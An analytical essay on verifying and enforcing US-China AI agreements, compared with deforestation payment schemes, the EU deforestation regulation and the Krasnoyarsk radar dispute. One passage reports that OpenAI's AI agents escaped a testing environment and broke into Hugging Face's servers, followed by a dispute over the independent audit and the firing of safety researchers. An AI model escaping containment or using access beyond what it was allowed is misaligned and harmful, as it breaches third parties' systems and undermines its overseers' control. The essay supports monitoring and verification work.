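Norway's first payment to Indonesia for reducing deforestation took much longer than either side had planned. Indonesia's forestry ministry measured the country's forest loss from satellite images, and in 2019 the two governments agreed that emissions had fallen enough in 2016–17 to earn a payment. They settled on 11.2 million tonnes at $5 each, or $56 million, then spent many months discussing how Norway should transfer the money to a new Indonesian environment fund. In September 2021, Indonesia ended the agreement, citing Norway's failure to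 pay. Norway replied that the talks about the transfer had been constructive. The two countries signed a new agreement a year later, and Norway then made the payment.

The agreement failed because the country that promised the reward did not deliver it, even though the monitored country had done its part and the satellite data were not in dispute. An AI agreement could fail in the same way. If the United States offered China better chips in return for limits on training, China would need some way to respond when the chips did not arrive.

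### Checking goods at Europe's border

The European Union's Deforestation Regulation, adopted in 2023, restricts trade without imposing obligations on foreign governments. It bars cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya, wood and many products made from them from the EU market if they come from land cleared after 2020, even if the clearing was legal. Importers must submit the coordinates of every plot, and a full outline for most plots above four hectares. Officials can then compare each plot with satellite images from before and after the cut-off.

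The importer supplies the location, the satellites supply the evidence, and the authorities of each EU country can seize the goods or fine the company. They must check 3% of the importers who buy from countries of standard risk, such as Brazil and Indonesia, every year. The maximum fine has to be at least 4% of a company's turnover in the EU. If the fine were all that a company had to fear, its expected cost would be tiny:

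0.03 × 4% = 0.12% of turnover.

Losing a shipment, or access to the European market, may worry it more.

The regulation's history is less impressive than its design. It was due to apply from the end of 2024, but the EU postponed it twice, by a year each time, after Brazil and other producers protested that it was unilateral and punitive and many European companies said they were not ready. Large and medium-sized companies must now comply from 30 December 2026, and most small ones from the middle of 2027. Condon (2026), in *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone*, reported that a September briefing for Australian exporters appeared to remove any doubt about the new date. In July the European Commission was still settling which products the rules cover, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (2026).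 Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) warned in October that large palm oil companies risked violations.

No importer has yet faced a penalty, so the regulation's effect on clearing is unknown. Its main weakness is that a farmer with freshly cleared land can sell to China, which buys most of Brazil's exported soy, while his neighbour's older fields supply Europe.

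| Arrangement | Who measured | Who could respond | What happened after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Fund | INPE, with a committee of scientists checking the method | Donors, by not paying | Smaller payment in 2017, freeze from 2019 to 2022, clearing rose anyway |
| Norway and Indonesia | Indonesia's forestry ministry | Norway by not paying, Indonesia by leaving | Norway paid late and Indonesia left |
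| EU regulation | Importers declare plots, authorities check images | EU countries, at their own border | Not yet tested |

American export controls on chips work much like the European regulation. Each government acts against companies it can regulate, and neither needs the consent of the country it wants to influence.

### What one state can do to another

Arms control is a closer parallel for a binding promise between rivals. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build such early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory and facing outwards, and this one was deep inland. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking spacecraft. The United States raised the matter in the treaty's consultative commission, published the accusation, and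 eventually refused to conclude new arms treaties until the radar was gone. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar, which never went into service.

Proposals for AI agreements include much the same steps. A government that sees something odd would first ask about it in private. The incident channel that Trump and Xi set up in September could carry such questions, and the two also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News. A private question is easy to ask and lets an innocent government explain, but it also gives a guilty one time to finish what it was doing.

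Publishing the evidence raises the pressure on the violating state. Governments used to hesitate to do this because a photograph could reveal how good their satellites were, but they can now buy and publish commercial images, as Epoch AI does. Pictures of a data center's cooling towers would persuade fewer people than a picture of a radar, because the towers are legal and only the computing inside the data center might not be.

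Restricting chips would hurt the violator more. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, to certify each country's rules for frontier AI. States without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Inside each country, a company that refused oversight could not amass such chips, and the government could impose sanctions on laboratories and data centres responsible for an undeclared run. Enforcing these limits requires knowing where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine checks on all three that could start within about a year, and suggest that these could later help monitor an international agreement.

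The United States has already used much of this threat against China. It restricts China's access to the best chips today, without any breach of an agreement, so it has less left to withhold. It could instead offer to relax the limits and threaten to restore them after a breach. Chinese companies also have Huawei's chips, which American penalties would not take away. Belfield assumed that progress would keep depending on ever more computing power, and wrote that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly, which they have.

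A state's last resort is to stop complying itself. The United States did this in 2002, when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after six months' notice, although it left to build missile defences and not because of a Soviet breach. A threat to resume large training runs is believable, because the threatening state's own laboratories would be eager to resume them. But carrying out the threat would destroy the agreement it is meant to protect. A state would be unlikely to do that over a run that was slightly too large, so small breaches might go unanswered until they became normal.

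A simple comparison shows when any of these threats can work. If a state keeps the gain from cheating whether or not others find out, it will be tempted whenever

gain > chance of detection × cost of the response.

A 50% chance of detection is enough to deter a violator if the penalty is twice the gain. If the gain exceeds the harshest available penalty, even certain detection will not deter it. The gain from clearing 40 hectares was never that large, but this is the most worrying case for AI because some people in both governments believe that a large enough lead could be permanent.

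*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) therefore starts with a more modest bargain. Each side would declare its training runs above a certain size and let the other monitor them, but neither would have to stop training. Daley thinks both might accept this if neither expects a small lead to last. They would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on the consequences, which would increase in steps, for example from extra inspections to a suspension of access to each other's markets.

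Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a more ambitious draft agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit both the size of training runs and dangerous AI research. They make verification a key part of the plan because the parties do not trust each other. A coalition could impose heavier penalties, since a violator would lose several trading partners at once, but more governments would have to agree that a breach had happened.

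In a paper published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, focus on what has to come before any of this. They recommend that the two countries research and develop verification methods both can trust, test them, and involve public authorities and the companies that would be subject to them. They present verification as a way to give each country confidence that the other is keeping its commitments, and as preparation for more capable systems that may need more ambitious measures. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, similarly argues that research done now can reduce the costs and security concerns that would otherwise block a later agreement.

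Some sceptics doubt that a treaty with penalties is achievable. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible at present, and recommends that each country improve AI safety separately. Under that arrangement, a state that disliked the other's conduct could only slow its own efforts, much as Norway could only stop paying. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control. It regards AI as a general-purpose technology that nobody can count and cap like missiles, and expects China, which is behind, to gain from slowing everyone else. The first objection is weaker for chips and buildings than for models, since analysts already count chips and buildings from outside. The second gives the United States a reason to demand good verification, but doesn't show that verification is impossible.

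### Whether the response arrives in time

An alert can stop a breach only if

time to notice + time to confirm + time to act < length of the breach.

If observers notice the 41-day training run at a 100 MW site after a week, take another week to rule out an innocent explanation, and give the other side two weeks to answer, 13 days remain to decide on a response and make it effective. With Nvidia's B200 chips, the same run takes 12 days and ends before the observers have finished confirming it. A state in a hurry would also choose a bigger site, and a site with ten times the power would need about a day using those chips.

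Governments rarely move at that speed, even when they do not need anyone's permission.

| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Training run of 10^26 FLOP, 100 MW, Nvidia B200 chips | 12 days |
| The same run with chips of the early 2020s | 41 days |
| Norway's freeze after Brazil's committees lapsed in 2019 | 48 days |
| From the US-China agreement in May 2026 to hold an AI dialogue to Trump's remark in November that the leaders had not discussed a definition | 6 months |
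| Building a 100 MW data centre in China | Under 12 months |
| Soviet admission about the Krasnoyarsk radar | 6 years |

Norway's decision is the fairest comparison, and it took longer than the training run even though one government made it alone, nobody disputed the facts, and the government only had to stop a payment.

The Krasnoyarsk case turned out well because a radar takes years to build. Data centres are also slow to build, though less so. Diplomats would have months to object to a breach of a rule about buildings or chips, but only days if the rule covered single training runs. The parties can gain time by regulating the slow steps. They could, for example, require a declaration when construction starts or when a large order of chips leaves the factory.

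Parties to an agreement can also save time by deciding beforehand how to respond to a suspected violation. Brazil's fastest sanctions need no new decision, as when a bank refuses a loan because PRODES shows a clearing on the farm. An AI agreement could similarly require that chip shipments to a party pause if it did not answer a question within three days, or if the records from a declared site stopped, until inspectors had visited. But a broken cable or an honest mistake could then start a dispute between two nuclear powers, so the first automatic step would have to be mild and easy to reverse.

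A late response still has some value, because a developer has to train the raw model further, test it and find chips to run it on, and each step takes time and leaves traces. But Daley writes that a system which detects a forbidden run only after the model exists and has been copied "provides information, not a warning". He wants the chips to produce records during the run, and he wants a quick procedure for challenging a suspicious site.

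### How many misses an agreement can survive

Brazil's government had good reason to celebrate in October 2026, when INPE estimated the year's clearing at 3,335 square kilometres, though that is still an area larger than Luxembourg. The harm grows with each hectare cleared, so an enforcement system that prevents most clearing has largely succeeded.

A limit meant to keep anyone from building one particular kind of dangerous model has to meet a much higher standard. Suppose that over the life of an agreement parties attempt ten forbidden runs, and that observers catch each one with a probability of 90%. The chance that at least one run escapes is

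1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

To bring it below 5%, observers would have to catch each run with a probability of about 99.5%.

How much one missed training run matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. If the parties mainly want to slow a race, a single run somewhat above the limit changes little, and they could treat it as Brazil treats a few thousand square kilometres of clearing. If they fear that one model could escape control or help someone make a biological weapon, a single missed run could lead to the harm the agreement was meant to prevent.

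There is a good reply to this pessimism. A forbidden run is not one event. Somebody has to obtain thousands of chips, find power for them, house them, hire people, prepare the data, train the model and then use it. Every step gives an observer another chance. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* favours layers of this sort, combining intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. Suppose that there are five checks and that each has only a 30% chance of catching the project. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

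1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the checks are independent. Whatever defeats one check often defeats the others too, especially when the violator is a careful state. Suppose half of all violators are careless, and each check catches them 55% of the time, while the other half are careful, and each check catches them only 5% of the time. Each check still catches 30% of violators on average, but five checks together now catch 98% of the careless and 23% of the careful, or about 60% overall. The careful violators are more likely to be governments with serious plans, so the 23% rate is the more worrying figure.

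More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of the five checks has a 5% chance a year of flagging an honest party, that party has a 23% chance of being flagged at least once a year. Requiring two checks to agree would reduce this to about 2%, but would also cut the chance of catching a real project from 83% to 47%, even if the checks are independent. It would be sensible for a single signal to justify a question through the incident channel, and for two that agree to justify a demand for inspection. INPE divides the work between its alerts and its yearly survey in a similar way.

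Governments cannot calculate how much risk of missing a violation is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could live with, and Daley points out that neither came from seismologists. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

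He expects a similar quarrel over AI, with opponents of an agreement presenting every imaginable way to cheat as proof that verification is hopeless. Some of their objections would be right. He proposes testing evasion methods in advance, with transparent funding, scenarios that both sides have accepted, and replication by other teams. A group of scientific experts spent two decades on similar work for nuclear tests before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but AI is moving far too fast for that schedule. Shih and colleagues also call for shared research. If the two countries had jointly measured how often a 10 MW site escapes notice, they would at least have a common estimate to argue from.

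### Who can silence the monitor

Any response depends on someone being free to report the breach. Brazil's president dismissed the head of INPE in 2019, but the satellites kept operating and the maps stayed public. An AI monitor relies on information that only the inspected company holds, so the company has more ways to limit what the monitor can learn and report.

A 2026 dispute at OpenAI shows how this can go wrong. In July the company revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. It brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter citing new reporting and research that OpenAI might have limited the independent audit and that the incident was broader than the company had acknowledged. OpenAI had meanwhile cited assessments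 by METR and a second organisation, Redwood Research, in its reply to a congressman's questions. In a follow-up letter, Representative Casar's office called that reply insufficient because the company had not released the logs.

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a thorough investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not describe what the three had shared.

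The researchers give a different account, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Korbak said the company told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. All three feared that colleagues would now hesitate to disagree openly, and they urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

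The public evidence does not settle who is right. Companies have secrets that an evaluator doesn't need to know, and an employee can break a reasonable rule with good intentions. But the effect on other employees may be the same either way. An engineer who has seen a colleague lose his job after talking to METR will be more careful about what she tells METR, and METR's next report may contain less even if nobody censors it.

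An agreement could reduce this problem by including a written list of what staff may tell a monitor. The list would protect the company's real secrets and any employee who stays within it. A body outside the company could review any proposed dismissal for contact with the monitor. The monitor should answer to the parties jointly, not to the laboratory it inspects. Daley suggests a jointly governed secretariat, and would let the inspected side check what the monitor had collected and passed on, since a state that fears spying will otherwise share very little.

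Rivals could also serve as monitors, because they have no reason to be lenient. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to test each other's public models. Between countries, however, an evaluator from one side would look like a spy to the other. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong proposes relying less on good faith. Third parties would run tests that others could repeat, systems would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and cryptography would let outsiders confirm the records without seeing the weights or the data.

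Repeatable tests would bring AI monitoring closer to PRODES, which INPE's critics could check for themselves. Someone would still have to decide which model to test. The scientists on the Amazon Fund's technical committee had public data and a sound method, but in 2019 the government they were checking let their committee expire.
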